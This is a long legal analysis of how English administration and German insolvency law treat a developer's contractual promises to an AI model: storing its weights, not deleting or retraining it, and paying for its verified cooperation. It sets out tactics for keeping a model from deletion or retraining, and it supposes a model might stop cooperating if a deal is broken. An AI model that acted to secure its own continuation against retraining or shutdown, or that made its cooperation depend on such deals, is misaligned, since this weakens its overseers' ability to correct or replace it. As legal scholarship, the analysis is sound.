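Under *Insolvency Act 1986, Schedule B1* (1986), an English administrator takes control of the company's property and manages its business. The directors need the administrator's consent for anything that could interfere with the administrator's powers, so the people who made a commitment to an AI model can no longer decide on their own to keep that commitment. The administrator must normally act in the interests of the creditors as a whole, and as quickly and efficiently as is reasonably practicable.

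The Schedule also makes the English administrator the company's agent. So if the administrator stops paying for storage, the company has broken the deed, and the representative's claim is against the company.

The clearest account of how this works comes from Scotland, where Schedule B1 also applies. Rangers Football Club had sold season tickets for four seasons in advance to Ticketus, a ticket business, for about £25.4 million. Income from those tickets was likely to make up about 60 percent of the club's cash flow, so bidders would pay less for the club if they had to hand over that income. The club's administrators asked whether anyone could stop them from terminating the contracts. In *Clark & Whitehouse (Joint Administrators of Rangers Football Club Plc), Re Directions*, Lord Hodge (2012) replied that they could terminate a contract only if its terms allowed it or the other side had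 seriously broken it. But they could have the club refuse to perform. If the club was insolvent and performance would harm the creditors as a whole, a court would order performance only in exceptional circumstances.

Lord Hodge also considered whether Ticketus could sue the administrators personally for inducing the club to break its contract. He thought they would probably have a defence if they reasonably believed that performance would impede the administration and was against the creditors' interests. An English judge had been more cautious on this point a few months earlier. Lord Hodge found it hard to see how administrators could properly refuse to perform a contract if the company turned out to be solvent.

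The In-House Lawyer's *Termination and disclaimer of contracts under Scots insolvency law* explains that, under Scots law, a refusal to perform ends the contract only if the other party accepts the breach. English law is the same. This gives the representative a choice that it does not have after a disclaimer. It can accept the breach and claim damages for the remaining 15 years of storage, but the company is then free to delete the model. Or it can refuse, which keeps the promise not to delete the model in force. A representative that cares more about the weights than about a small dividend should usually refuse.

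A promise that survives may still be hard to enforce. Under the moratorium in paragraph 43 of the Schedule, nobody may start or continue legal proceedings against the company without the English administrator's consent or the court's permission. Courts rarely give permission for an ordinary money claim. Employment Cases Update's *McCartney & Unite v Nortel Networks* (2010) reports that a judge refused permission because the claimants could claim in the insolvency like other creditors and their debts were not exceptional. The 10 million that the developer owes once checks verify the model's cooperation is also an ordinary money claim.

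The representative therefore has an unsecured claim, worth about as much as it would be in a liquidation. The representative may also have to wait for payment, because an English administrator generally needs the court's permission to pay unsecured creditors anything beyond the share of floating-charge assets reserved for them.

One exception that could help a model is paragraph 66, which allows an English administrator to make a payment likely to assist the purpose of the administration. The administrator could easily justify spending 100,000 on a year's storage if important researchers would resign over the deletion of old models, or if a buyer wanted the developer's commitments honoured, but not out of concern for the model alone.

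The representative could also ask the English administrator to include storage in the proposals, which go to creditors within eight weeks and usually to a vote within ten. But in the worked example, the representative's claims come to at most about 6.5 million out of 500 million, or 1.3 percent, while the checks are pending, so the computing suppliers would decide the vote.

### BLV Realty and the interests of creditors as a whole

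Estates Gazette's *BLV Realty Organization Ltd and another v Batten and others* reports the main English decision on breaking a contract during administration. A company set up to redevelop properties had a bank facility of £146.5 million and hired BLV in 2007 to manage the project. The project ran late and over budget, and the company defaulted on its loan. When BLV threatened to have the company wound up over unpaid invoices, the bank obtained an administration order so that the company could finish building and sell the units. The administrators decided that BLV was not competent to complete the project on time and on budget, and terminated its contract, alleging breaches that BLV could not put right.

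BLV asked the court to replace the administrators under paragraph 74, which lets a creditor complain that an administrator is unfairly harming its interests. It argued that they had terminated the contract wrongfully. It also questioned their independence, because their firm had advised the bank on its security before the administration.

Mr Justice Norris refused, holding that BLV would lose even if the termination was wrongful, which he could not decide without a full trial. The administrators owed their duty to the creditors as a class, and breaking one creditor's contract might benefit the class. In a passage that Lord Hodge quoted and agreed with, Norris gave the example of replacing a contractor with somebody cheaper or better. Administrators might also end most contracts and keep one, such as a contract "to maintain the principal asset". A court should interfere only if the administrators'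 decision rested on a mistake of law or was conspicuously unfair to a particular creditor or contractor. These administrators had made a commercial judgment and explained it, and the bank's agreement with them did not prove that it controlled them.

The judge also reasoned that paragraph 74 protects creditors in their capacity as creditors, whereas BLV was complaining as a contractor that had lost a job. BLV still had the same rights as any other unsecured creditor over its unpaid invoices. A representative that objected to the deletion of a model would probably fail for the same reason, because the deletion would not reduce the representative's share of the dividend.

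Norris also refused to lift the moratorium. BLV was in substance trying to enforce its contract, and the moratorium was meant to hold back claims like BLV's for fees and damages. BLV had also asked the court to remove the administrators unless they paid it in full, and Norris refused because that would have let BLV get around the moratorium.

His example of the principal asset suggests that an English administrator would keep paying a cloud provider to store the weights of the developer's newest model until a sale. The same reasoning does not protect a retired model that nobody wants to buy.

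### Sunberry and the balance of losses

In *Innovate Logistics Ltd v Sunberry Properties Ltd*, the Court of Appeal refused to let a landlord enforce its lease, even though a landlord has stronger rights than BLV had. Innovate ran a cold store in Derbyshire and went into administration on 30 June 2008, while holding £20 million of its customers' frozen food. The administrators sold the business the same day to a company in the Yearsley group, a larger competitor, and gave it a six-month licence to occupy the store. They accepted that the lease did not allow the licence. The landlord, Sunberry, asked for permission to sue for an order ending it.

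In *Innovate Logistics Ltd v Sunberry Properties Ltd* (2008), the first judge gave permission and called the administrators' conduct "quite reprehensible". He had relied on a witness statement explaining the sale when he made the administration order two weeks earlier, but nobody had reminded him of it. Lord Justice Mummery and his two colleagues reversed the decision.

The court applied guidance from an earlier case, *Atlantic Computer Systems*. Under that guidance, a court compares the applicant's loss if permission is refused with the other creditors' loss if it is given, and the applicant has to show that a refusal would be inequitable. Innovate's customers owed it £8.9 million, and would probably have deducted their losses from that sum if Yearsley had been unable to deliver their food. Sunberry was receiving rent at the full rate, but monthly instead of quarterly in advance. It stood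 to lose a little interest and some bargaining power over Yearsley, which it wanted to persuade to take on the lease.

Under *Atlantic Computer Systems*, courts attach great importance to a landlord's property rights and allow only strictly limited interference with them. A representative with no property rights in the model's weights has a weaker case. Lord Hodge said that courts would be slow to lift the moratorium for someone whose rights were purely contractual.

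But the interference with Sunberry's rights was temporary. Yearsley was due to leave on 10 October, and although the lease would continue after that, Sunberry could seek permission to end it and take the building back. Deleting a model, by contrast, is permanent if there is no other copy, and this is the representative's best argument for permission. However, the Court of Appeal compared financial losses, and a foundation may lose no money when a developer deletes a model.

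### When a court might hold the company to its promise

In *Astor Chemicals v Synthetic Technology* (1990), Mr Justice Vinelott required a company in administration to keep to its contract. Courts had generally allowed receivers, who sell a company's assets for one secured lender, to break the company's contracts. Vinelott did not treat administrators the same way, because an administrator manages the company and does not work for a single creditor.

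Lord Hodge doubted that this reasoning still holds. Since 2003, English administrators have had an express duty to the creditors as a whole, and in a clear insolvency that duty can conflict with one party's contract much as a receiver's duty did. Sunberry's barrister also cited *Astor* without success. *Astor* still supports the view that contractual rights survive administration and that a court can grant an injunction, but it is a poor guide to how often a court would do so.

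An Australian case, later reversed on appeal, gives a better idea of when an injunction might be available. In April 2017 the administrators of a Sydney synagogue dismissed its rabbi, Benzion Milecki. As Norton Rose Fulbright (2017) reports, Justice Brereton found that the contract incorporated orthodox Jewish law, under which a rabbi keeps his post for life unless a religious court finds that he has failed in his fundamental duties. No religious court had done so. The judge held that administrators have only the powers over contracts that the directors had before them, and that the dismissal was a breach.

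Milecki refused to accept the breach and asked for an injunction. His contract cost $31,666 a month, according to Australian Jewish News' *South Head to close at midday on Friday*, a large sum for a company that owed its ordinary unsecured creditors only about $129,000 on the Federal Court of Australia's figures. But Milecki agreed to go without pay until the next creditors' meeting, about three weeks away, and the judge stopped the administrators from acting on the dismissal. The judge added that if the company could not afford to pay the rabbi, he would just have a money claim, which the administration would suspend, and nobody would be in contempt of court.

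Within days of Milecki's success, one of the administrators announced that the synagogue would close and that he would recommend liquidation. In June 2018 an appeal court overturned the ruling (J-Wire, *Rabbi Milecki’s termination found to be legal*, 2018). As Milecki understood it, the reason was that Jewish law bound the congregation but not the company that employed him (J-Wire, *Rabbi Milecki has his say*). If so, the dismissal did not break the contract in the way he had argued, and we can learn little from the appeal about whether Brereton was right to restrain what he thought was a breach.

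These cases suggest that a court is more likely to grant an order if the company only has to refrain from doing something and the creditors lose little by it. An order is also more likely if it will last only a short time and damages would be a poor substitute. Norton Rose Fulbright adds that courts would be reluctant to make an order that administrators had to pay for personally. A claimant with a property right has a better chance of getting an order. In the case summarised in XXIV Old Buildings' *Bristol Alliance v Bennett*, the court followed an old rule that a contract to sell land binds the seller's trustee in bankruptcy as it bound the seller.

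A promise not to delete a retired model fits this pattern well, provided that the representative removes the cost, as Milecki did. Storage costs about 8,300 a month at the contract price, or 1,700 at the cheaper price assumed earlier. If the representative offers to pay this for two months while it arranges to collect a copy, the estate loses almost nothing, whereas deletion would cause a permanent loss that damages would not repair. An English court would have good reason to give permission and grant the injunction, although no court has yet considered such a case.

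In England, the representative might also be able to rely on *Ex parte James* (1874). An English administrator is an officer of the court, and since that case the English courts have not allowed their officers to insist on their strict legal rights when that would be unfair. Ticketus had to concede that this principle did not apply in a Scottish insolvency. A judge might well think it unfair to delete a model when somebody has offered to pay for its storage, even if the judge doubts that models have interests.

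An English administrator might still object that a copy in the representative's hands would reduce the sale value of the company's technology or create a security risk. The representative could propose that a neutral custodian keep an encrypted copy instead. The representative would also have to act quickly, because nobody has to warn it before wiping a disk. On the day of the appointment, it should ask the administrator for a written undertaking not to delete the weights, and apply to the court if the administrator refuses.

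The promise not to retrain a valuable model is much harder to enforce. In the earlier example, the restriction lowered the price of the weights by 10 million. A court that weighed losses as in *Sunberry* would probably refuse permission to enforce the promise, because the creditors would lose that money if it were enforced, while the representative might lose nothing if it were not. The representative may therefore do worse in administration than in liquidation, where a separate promise not to retrain would probably survive and a court might enforce it by injunction.

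### When storage becomes a priority cost

An English administrator who chooses to benefit from an old contract may have to pay for that benefit in full as a priority cost, ahead of the unsecured creditors. Lawyers call this the *Lundy Granite* principle, after a nineteenth-century case. It applies if the company made the contract before the insolvency, the contract continued afterwards, and the administrator elected to keep its benefit for the purposes of the proceedings.

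In October 2025, the High Court examined what counts as an election. Argentex, a currency firm, had agreed to exchange money for its customers at fixed rates on future dates, and had covered itself with matching contracts at its banks. The banks closed those contracts shortly before Argentex went into special administration (a version of administration for payment firms) in July 2025. That left 3,346 open customer transactions. Argentex would owe the customer money on some of them and be owed money on others.

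Argentex's administrators wanted to know whether they would create priority costs by letting the contracts mature without performing them, or by using a contract term to close them out and fix the sums due. Judge Agnello (2025), in *Daniel Conway & Ors v Matthew Plass & Ors*, held that neither would. Letting the contracts mature would not create priority costs because doing nothing is not an election. Closing out was a deliberate step, and the customers Argentex owed money argued that it benefited the estate by giving everybody certainty. The judge accepted that it might help the administrators collect debts of a known amount, but did not regard this as a benefit under the terms of the contracts, so those customers remained unsecured creditors.

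Her decision does not rule out other results. Restructuring GlobalView points out that ending a contract could create a priority cost if it allowed the estate to keep property or recover more money.

Suppose an English administrator keeps a developer's model running for six months while looking for a buyer. If a cloud provider hosts the model, its charges for that period will be a priority cost, and the provider would probably cut off the service if nobody paid. However, the developer owned the weights before it signed the deed promising the representative that it would store them, and the administrator can run the model without relying on the deed. Under the test applied in Agnello, using the model is therefore probably not an election to keep the benefit of the deed. The storage promise then remains unsecured, and the weights stay in storage for those six months only because the business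 needs them.

The answer could change if the English administrator used something that the deed does provide, which in the worked example is the representative's advice. If the administrator asked for that advice to reassure buyers about the model, the representative could argue that the estate had chosen to keep the contract and must pay for storage in the meantime. The argument is stronger where the deed promises payment for cooperation. If the deed secures the model's continuing help with security testing, and the administrator keeps using it on the agreed terms, any payment earned during the administration could be a priority cost. Payment for help given before the administration would still be unsecured.

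Disputes about rent suggest roughly how much the estate would have to pay. In *Sunberry* the Court of Appeal thought that a landlord had no absolute right to rent as a priority cost. A year later, in a case reported by Estates Gazette, the High Court held that administrators who use premises under a lease must pay the rent, and cannot reduce it because they use only part of the building. It also held that they owed a whole quarter's rent if it fell due while they were using the premises. The Court of Appeal overruled that point in *Jervis v Pillar Denton* (2014), and rent now accrues daily for as long as the use continues. On the same basis, six months of storage at 100,000 a year would cost the estate about 50,000. The fees for the remaining years would not become a priority cost merely because the administrator had used the contract for a while.

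A developer and a representative could write the deed so that the developer needs a licence from the representative to run the model, and the licence fee pays for storage. Anyone who kept the model running would then be using a benefit under the deed and would probably have to pay the fee. The protection would last only as long as the estate had a use for the model.

### The move into liquidation

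Administration ends automatically after a year unless the creditors or the court extend it, although Lord Hodge noted that many administrations last for several years. If the company survives, its contracts survive too, but the rescue often includes a company voluntary arrangement, in which creditors holding at least 75 percent by value of the votes cast can reduce what the company owes to all of them. A representative with 1.3 percent of the claims could not prevent that. If there is nothing left to distribute, the company can go straight from administration to dissolution, and the deed then ends with the company without a liquidator having to disclaim it.

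If there is money for unsecured creditors, the English administrator can instead move the company into a creditors' voluntary liquidation by filing a notice, and usually becomes its liquidator. The same person may then have a power to disclaim that they lacked the day before. The liquidator can use it at once, as in *Hans Place*, and would probably end the whole deed.

The prospect of liquidation also weakens the representative's position during the administration. A judge who knows that a liquidator could soon disclaim the deed has less reason to make the company perform it now, and an English administrator who expects to become the liquidator has less reason to negotiate. If the representative wins an injunction against deletion, it should use the time this gives it to get a copy of the weights out of the company.

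## How a German insolvency administrator chooses between performance and refusal

Once insolvency proceedings open in Germany, neither side can enforce what is left of an unfinished contract unless the insolvency administrator chooses to perform it. An administrator who wants to be rid of a contract can therefore leave it alone. In the worked example, this would be enough to escape the storage promise, whereas an English liquidator would have to serve a notice.

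### Which contracts the election covers

Section 103 of the German Insolvency Code covers mutual contracts that neither side has fully performed when the proceedings open. In a mutual contract, each side makes its promise in return for the other's, as a buyer and a seller do. Jacoby and Weiland (2013) explain in *Verträge in der Insolvenz* why both sides must have something left to do. If only the company has performed, the administrator collects what the other party owes. If only the other party has performed, it is an ordinary unsecured creditor. If neither has finished, each could normally hold back its own performance until the other performed, and section 103 preserves that protection in the insolvency.

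An administrator can have this choice even when little work is left to do. In *IX ZR 70/24* (2025), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, treated an insolvent roofer's contract as unfinished because his work still had defects that he could have put right and the customer had not paid in full. But the unfinished obligations must be among the main ones that the parties exchange, according to a 2019 decision covered in a University of Mannheim lecture, *Vorlesung Insolvenz und Sanierung FS 2024 Teil 05* (2024). The representative's duty to advise therefore has to be one of the main obligations, or the administrator may not have the choice at all.

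Section 108 automatically continues some service contracts, which would suit the representative, since storage is a service. But Jacoby and Weiland describe a 2011 case in which the Bundesgerichtshof refused to apply that section to an insolvent school's contracts with its pupils. The estate would have had to pay for the teaching with its own money, so the German insolvency administrator could instead choose between performance and refusal under section 103. A promise to store a model for 15 more years would use up the estate's money in the same way.

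### Making the choice

The German insolvency administrator chooses performance by telling the other party, and section 103 sets no deadline for this. If the other party requests a decision, the administrator must answer "without delay", in the words of Schultze & Braun's English translation of the *Insolvency Code*. Mayer Brown's *German Insolvency Law* (2023) explains that this leaves a reasonable time to consider the consequences. That may be long enough to get the creditors' committee's consent or to wait for the first report meeting, which the court must hold within three months of the opening of proceedings.

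A German insolvency administrator who does not answer a demand to choose in time can no longer insist on performance, so silence amounts to a refusal. In England silence has the opposite effect, because a liquidator who does not answer a demand within 28 days loses the power to disclaim. A German representative who demands a decision can only make a refusal come sooner. The representative would usually do better to wait until a buyer has shown interest in the model, and to ask for a copy of the weights in the meantime.

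The choice needs no particular form, and conduct can be enough. If the German insolvency administrator asks for the advice due under the contract, the representative could argue that this was a demand for performance, which would commit the estate to the rest of the contract. A careful administrator would therefore ask for the advice under a new, short agreement.

A German insolvency administrator who uses another party's property does not necessarily choose to perform the contract. Jacoby and Weiland discuss a 2007 case in which an administrator used leased vehicles and then refused to perform the lease. The owner could claim the agreed rent as compensation for the delay in returning the vehicles, but the claim was a priority cost only if the administrator had taken possession for the estate and deliberately excluded the owner. A company that rents out the servers holding a model's weights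 could have the same difficulty getting priority for its rent. English courts, however, treat rent as a priority cost for as long as an English administrator uses the premises.

### What each choice does to the claim

If the German insolvency administrator chooses performance, section 55 makes the company's remaining obligations a priority cost. The estate would pay the whole storage bill of 1.5 million before the unsecured creditors received anything. The administrator would also have to keep the promise not to delete or retrain the model.

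If a German insolvency administrator chooses performance, the contract continues on its original terms. An administrator who offers two years of storage instead of 15 has refused to perform and proposed a new contract, which the representative might still be wise to accept. Jacoby and Weiland point out that the other party's option to extend is generally part of the contract the administrator has chosen to perform. If the representative could extend storage for another 20 years, the estate would have to allow for that, so an option that looks like extra protection for the model makes refusal more likely.

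After a refusal, the representative has an unsecured claim for non-performance, which the Bundesgerichtshof classifies as a claim for damages. Jacoby and Weiland also report a competing view. On that view, a German insolvency administrator who refuses has not breached any duty, so the claim is for the estimated value of the original promise under section 45.

This dispute could matter a great deal for a model. A claim for damages faces the same problem as in England, because the representative may have lost no money itself. On the competing view, the claim is for the market value of the 15 years of storage, which does not depend on who benefits from it.

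Mayer Brown explains that the calculation nets the two sides' obligations against each other. If giving advice would have cost the representative 10,000 a year, its net loss is 90,000 a year for 15 years. The Code's rules for recurring payments add up the outstanding payments and deduct simple interest at the statutory rate, normally 4 percent. Applied to storage by analogy, these rules produce a claim of about 1.04 million and a dividend of about 208,000, which would pay for roughly two years at the contract price.

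### The 2002 change of doctrine

German courts have changed their position on what happens to an unfinished contract when insolvency proceedings open. Streit (2019), in *Vorlesung Insolvenz und Sanierung FS 2019 Teil 06*, describes the older case law, under which the opening extinguished both sides' claims to performance. Refusing performance only confirmed that the claims had ended, while choosing performance created them again. Some academics held instead that the opening changed nothing and that the refusal itself turned the contract into a claim for damages.

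On 25 April 2002 the Bundesgerichtshof abandoned its view that the opening of insolvency proceedings extinguishes the parties' claims to performance. The claims continue to exist, but the parties cannot enforce them. If the German insolvency administrator chooses performance, the claims become new claims by and against the estate.

The last step protects the creditors, although it sounds artificial. In the 2002 case, a builder had assigned its right to payment to a lender as security before becoming insolvent. If the right to payment for work done after insolvency proceedings opened had been the old one, the lender could have taken that money even though the estate had paid for the work. Treating this right as a new claim gave the money to the estate. The old doctrine had reached the same result by extinguishing the claims and recreating them, which the court now considered unnecessary.

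Since 2002, therefore, a refusal has not ended the contract. In the roofer's case, the appeal court in Oldenburg took the view that the refusal lasts only as long as the proceedings. On that view, if the contract is still unfinished when the proceedings end, the customer can demand performance again, unless it has already claimed damages for non-performance in the insolvency. The Bundesgerichtshof reversed that decision for a different reason and did not rule on this point.

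If the developer has been broken up, it leaves the register and nobody is left to perform the storage promise. But if the creditors have approved a restructuring plan and the developer survives, the promise might become enforceable again for the rest of its 20 years. The representative would therefore have to decide during the proceedings whether to file its claim and take about 208,000, or hold back in the hope that the promise revives.

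Holding back is risky. A restructuring plan can bind even creditors who filed no claim, and the law is unsettled on how far a plan can bind a party that has deliberately waited under an unfinished contract. While it waits, the representative cannot use its suspended claim to prevent deletion. A representative should probably hold back only if the company is likely to survive and a copy of the weights is stored safely.

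### Separating old obligations from new ones

Under section 105, if a contract is divisible and the other party has already performed part of its side, its claim to be paid for that part remains unsecured, even if the German insolvency administrator chooses performance for the rest. Mayer Brown explains that without this rule, an administrator who wanted further deliveries would have to pay off the old debts in full, or else refuse performance and negotiate a new contract, possibly on worse terms.

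Jacoby and Weiland illustrate the rule with an insolvent car dealer. One customer has ordered two cars at €50,000 each, and another has ordered a lorry at €100,000. Each customer has paid €50,000 in advance. If the administrator chooses performance, the first customer gets one car for a further €50,000 and has only an unsecured claim for the car it has already paid for. The second customer gets the whole lorry for a further €50,000, because a lorry cannot be divided.

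A contract with a representative is probably more like the order for two cars. In the roofer's case, the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that it interprets divisibility as broadly as possible. A contract is divisible if someone can objectively work out the value of the part performed and the matching share of the price, with an expert's help if necessary. The transfer of a plot of land is indivisible, and so was a service with a flat fee per case that nobody could break down.

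A roofer had worked on a building in Wilhelmshaven and was claiming about €68,700 when his insolvency proceedings opened. His insolvency administrator refused to finish the job but still wanted payment for the work already done. The lower courts rejected the claim because the customer had never formally accepted the roof. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the opening of insolvency proceedings itself splits a divisible contract into a performed part and an unperformed part. The estate can claim the price of the performed part, less the cost of fixing its defects, without performing the rest. The court sent the case back to the appeal court to work out the sum.

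The split affects the 10 million that the developer promised for the model's cooperation. If the model cooperated before the insolvency proceedings opened, the developer has already received what the payment is for, so the payment would remain an unsecured claim even if the German insolvency administrator chose to keep the contract. This assumes that a court would treat the cooperation as part of what the representative's side supplied. Because the model cannot be a party, the contract should expressly say that the cooperation counts as part of that side's performance.

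The contract's divisibility may help the model, even though it looks like a disadvantage. If the contract were indivisible, choosing performance would make the 10 million a priority cost too, and hardly any German insolvency administrator would accept that to keep a storage agreement. The table assumes that the checks have already verified the model's cooperation, and leaves out discounting and the saved cost of advice.

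| Choice | Paid for storage | Paid for cooperation | Promise not to delete or retrain | Dividend for other creditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 300,000 | 2 million | unenforceable, with a claim of uncertain value | 20 percent |
| Performance of a divisible contract | 1.5 million | 1.98 million | binding on the estate | 19.8 percent |
| Performance of an indivisible contract | 1.5 million | 10 million | binding on the estate | 18.1 percent |

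If the checks are still pending, the German insolvency administrator can use section 191 of the Code instead of guessing the odds. In an interim distribution, the administrator counts a conditional claim at its full amount but holds back the share due on it, which would be 2 million here. In the final distribution, the administrator excludes the claim if the condition has become so unlikely that the claim has no value, and otherwise deposits the money.

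A refusal could defeat this protection, because the representative could no longer insist that the checkers get access to the model. Under section 162 of the Civil Code, a condition counts as fulfilled if the party who would be disadvantaged by its fulfilment prevents it in bad faith. But an insolvency administrator who merely uses a statutory right to refuse performance is probably not acting in bad faith.

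Section 105 separates performance before insolvency proceedings open from performance afterwards. It does not let the German insolvency administrator pick among the company's future obligations, for example by keeping the representative's advice and dropping the ban on retraining. As in England, that requires separate contracts, which make it easier to keep the cheap promise and refuse the expensive one. With a single contract, the insolvency administrator must keep or refuse all the remaining promises together, which is better for the model only if the administrator badly wants something that the representative provides.

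Whether a claim counts as old or new can depend on what the payment is for. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *IX ZR 149/25* (2026), a landlord wanted a lease's security deposit topped up after the tenant's insolvency. The court held that this claim did not date from before insolvency proceedings opened if the deposit secured only debts that arose afterwards. By analogy, a developer's duty to refill a reserve fund for future storage might also count as new if the administrator has chosen performance.

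### Whose interests count

In the roofer's case, the Bundesgerichtshof said that section 103 is meant to preserve the link between the two sides' obligations, but above all to let the German insolvency administrator perform a contract for the benefit of the estate. The section does not require anyone to weigh the other party's loss, so the administrator need not consider how much deletion would matter to the representative, let alone to the model.

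The German insolvency administrator owes duties to the creditors and is personally liable under section 60 for breaching them negligently. The Bundesgerichtshof's *IX ZR 125/17* (2020) concerned a claim for damages over an insolvency administrator's spending, including on coaching. The court judges such business decisions by whether they serve the best possible payment of the creditors as a whole, taking account of the goal the creditors have set for the proceedings. As in an English administration, concern for a model would not by itself justify paying for storage. The spending would be easier to defend if the creditors had voted to continue the business and its safety team relied on the older models.

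Section 61 creates a second personal risk for the German insolvency administrator. If the estate cannot pay a priority cost that the administrator created, the administrator must personally compensate the creditor, unless they can show that they could not have known at the time that the estate would probably run short. Jacoby and Weiland stress that the administrator bears the burden of proof. A 15-year commitment is therefore uncomfortable for the administrator, even in an estate with 100 million to distribute. Before closing the proceedings, the administrator would have to pay the storage costs in advance, set the money aside, or find a buyer to take over the contract.

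These rules encourage a German insolvency administrator to refuse unprofitable contracts. An administrator who refuses a profitable contract may have to compensate the creditors, but refusing an unprofitable one carries almost no risk. The representative cannot sue over the decision itself, because section 103 allows the administrator to refuse.

The representative also cannot gain much from a few goodwill payments. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *IX ZR 150/21* (2023), a creditor had received part of an unsecured claim and expected the rest in full. The court held that this expectation alone could not override the principle of equal treatment. So if a German insolvency administrator paid for three months of storage while looking for a buyer, the representative would need an express agreement to be sure of payment for a fourth month.

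### When performance pays

A German insolvency administrator should choose performance if the contract is worth more to the estate than it costs, after deducting the dividend the estate would have to pay on a refusal. For a retired model, the remaining storage would cost about 1.16 million in present value, discounted by the Code's method, and a refusal would cost about 208,000 in dividends. Keeping the contract therefore makes sense if it brings the estate at least about 950,000.

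The ban on retraining can change this result. Suppose the contract concerns the developer's newest model and, as in the earlier example, the restriction lowers the sale price by 10 million. The contract would then have to bring in about 11 million. A promise that covers only retired models is much more likely to survive than one that also restricts the company's most valuable asset.

The choice also depends on the dividend. If the estate could pay 90 percent of each claim, refusal would cost it about 940,000, and performance would be worthwhile for a benefit of only 220,000. A developer that enters proceedings early, while it still has plenty of assets, is therefore more likely to keep its promises.

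The benefit of performance could come from a buyer who wants a cooperative model. A model might be helping with security testing in return for later payment and the storage of its weights, and the buyer might fear that it would stop cooperating if it learned that the company had broken the deal. Later models might learn about the broken deal too. There is little evidence that models react this way, but the German insolvency administrator doesn't have to settle whether they do. They can ask for two bids, one with the contract and one without, and choose performance if the difference is large enough.

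A representative can also make performance attractive by paying for it. If donors promised the developer 110,000 a year for storage that costs 100,000, the contract would earn the estate 10,000 a year, and the insolvency administrator would have a reason to keep it. But the donors would be buying a service from a failing company, and might find it simpler to store a copy themselves.

### The preliminary phase

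The administrator cannot choose between performance and refusal until the court opens the proceedings. This can take up to about three months from the application, and the court normally appoints a preliminary insolvency administrator in the interim to protect the company's assets and find out whether there is enough money for full proceedings. Contracts remain in force meanwhile. According to Streit, section 103 does not extend by analogy to a preliminary administrator, so the representative cannot get a binding choice of performance yet.

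How likely a new storage bill is to be paid in this phase depends on the powers the court has given the preliminary insolvency administrator. A "strong" preliminary administrator controls the company's assets and can create debts that become priority costs once the proceedings open. Charges under an existing long-term contract also become priority costs if the strong administrator uses what the other party provides. Jacoby and Weiland report that courts rarely appoint a strong administrator, partly because of the risk of personal liability. A "weak" administrator only consents to the company's own transactions, and that consent does not give a supplier priority.

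The court usually solves this by authorising particular debts in advance. The application names the supplier, the service and the likely cost, and shows how the company will pay. For a model's weights, it might list the cloud provider and a monthly charge of about 8,300. The court cannot grant authority retrospectively and does not publish the order, so the provider should ask to see it before relying on payment. The authorisation gives the bill priority, but the provider may still go unpaid if the estate later runs out of money even for priority costs.

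The Bundesgerichtshof developed these authorisations for debts that the business depends on to continue. Hosting for the developer's main product clearly qualifies, but storage for a retired model may not. The representative could suggest including both in the same hosting order, since the storage would add little to the cost.

### When the existing managers stay in charge

In debtor-in-possession proceedings, the company itself chooses between performance and refusal under section 279 of the *Insolvency Statute* (German Law Archive, 2024). A choice made without the supervisor's agreement is normally still valid, so the managers could keep the contract with the representative even if the supervisor objected.

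The directors of such a company have less freedom than this suggests. They must put the creditors' interests first, and since 2021 the Code has made them personally liable on the same basis as a German insolvency administrator. But they know why the company made the promise, which staff care about it and whether the model's cooperation has been useful, so they are better placed to make a commercial case for performance. A German insolvency administrator from outside may see only a storage bill, with no explanation of why the company is paying it.

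### Releasing the weights from the estate

A German insolvency administrator can also release a burdensome asset from the estate (*Freigabe*), returning control of it to the company. Section 35 expressly provides for the release of a self-employed person's business. The person can ask for it, and the administrator must answer within a month. For companies, the power rests on case law, and contaminated land is a typical example. Release is separate from the power to refuse a contract under section 103, and it does not remove the estate's obligations under a contract that the administrator has chosen to perform.

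If nobody wants to buy a retired model, the German insolvency administrator might release its weights and the disk that holds them. Unlike an English disclaimer, a release returns control of the weights to the directors, who may have made the original promise. The company would have no money for storage, but the directors could give the disk to the representative without taking anything from the creditors.

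The representative should therefore ask for a release as soon as it is clear that the weights have no sale value, and offer to collect the disk. If the weights are in a cloud account, the representative would also have to arrange with the provider to take over the account or download a copy before the insolvency administrator lets the hosting contract lapse.

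## Contracts and promises that fall outside the German choice

Under section 103, the insolvency administrator can choose whether to perform or refuse a contract only while both sides still have main obligations to perform. If the representative has finished its part and the developer has not, the lack of a choice hurts the model, because the administrator cannot choose performance and so give the old promise priority as a cost of the insolvency. If the developer has finished its part, the model benefits, because the administrator has nothing left to refuse.

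### When one side has already performed

Suppose the representative in the worked example owed advice for only the first five years and has given it. The developer still owes 15 years of storage. The representative is now an ordinary unsecured creditor, and section 45 of the Insolvency Code converts its claim into money at its estimated value when the proceedings opened. The storage is worth about 1.16 million when discounted by the Code's method for recurring payments, so a 20 percent dividend is about 231,000.

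This is slightly more than the 208,000 the representative would get after a refusal, because there is no future advice to deduct. The claim is also easier to prove, because section 45 undoubtedly applies here and bases the amount on the value of the promised service rather than on the representative's loss.

If the checks have verified the model's cooperation but the 10 million is not due for another five years, section 41 treats the sum as due immediately and deducts interest. At 4 percent, this reduces the claim to about 8.3 million, and the payout is 1.67 million. A promise to store weights for the lifetime of the company has no fixed duration, so somebody has to estimate its value. In a break-up the estimate would be low, as in an English liquidation.

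A promise not to retrain the model is a less clear case. Section 38, in Schultze & Braun's translation, defines an insolvency creditor as someone with a "financial claim". The representative could argue that such a promise is not financial and therefore still binds the estate. The insolvency administrator would reply that the promise lowers the price of an asset, and that a purely contractual right gives the representative no rights over the asset itself. The administrator's argument seems stronger, because otherwise any creditor could restrict the use of the estate's property with a suitably worded promise.

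An English liquidator may disclaim an unprofitable contract even if only the company still has obligations under it. In the Save case, the Court of Appeal considered the fact that AIG had already given its help, but did not treat it as a bar to disclaimer. The English contract remains binding until the liquidator disclaims it. In Germany, a representative that has finished its part loses the right to demand performance as soon as the insolvency proceedings open.

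The representative is much safer if the developer performs first. If the developer has already handed over a copy of the weights and paid an outside provider for 20 years of storage in the representative's name, the insolvency administrator can demand only the advice that the representative still owes. As Jacoby and Weiland point out, the rules on unfinished contracts do not undo completed performance, although the estate may be able to reclaim it under the separate rules on avoidance, which cover certain transfers made before the insolvency. But a developer that wants to verify a model's cooperation before compensating it will not want to perform first.

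### Gratuitous promises

A promise for which the developer gets nothing in return is not a mutual contract, so section 103 does not apply to it either. Under section 39, a claim on such a promise ranks behind ordinary unsecured claims, the interest on them since the proceedings opened, the creditors' costs of taking part, and fines. Only shareholder loans and similar claims come later in the statutory list. In the worked example, the estate would need about five times as much money before such a claim received anything.

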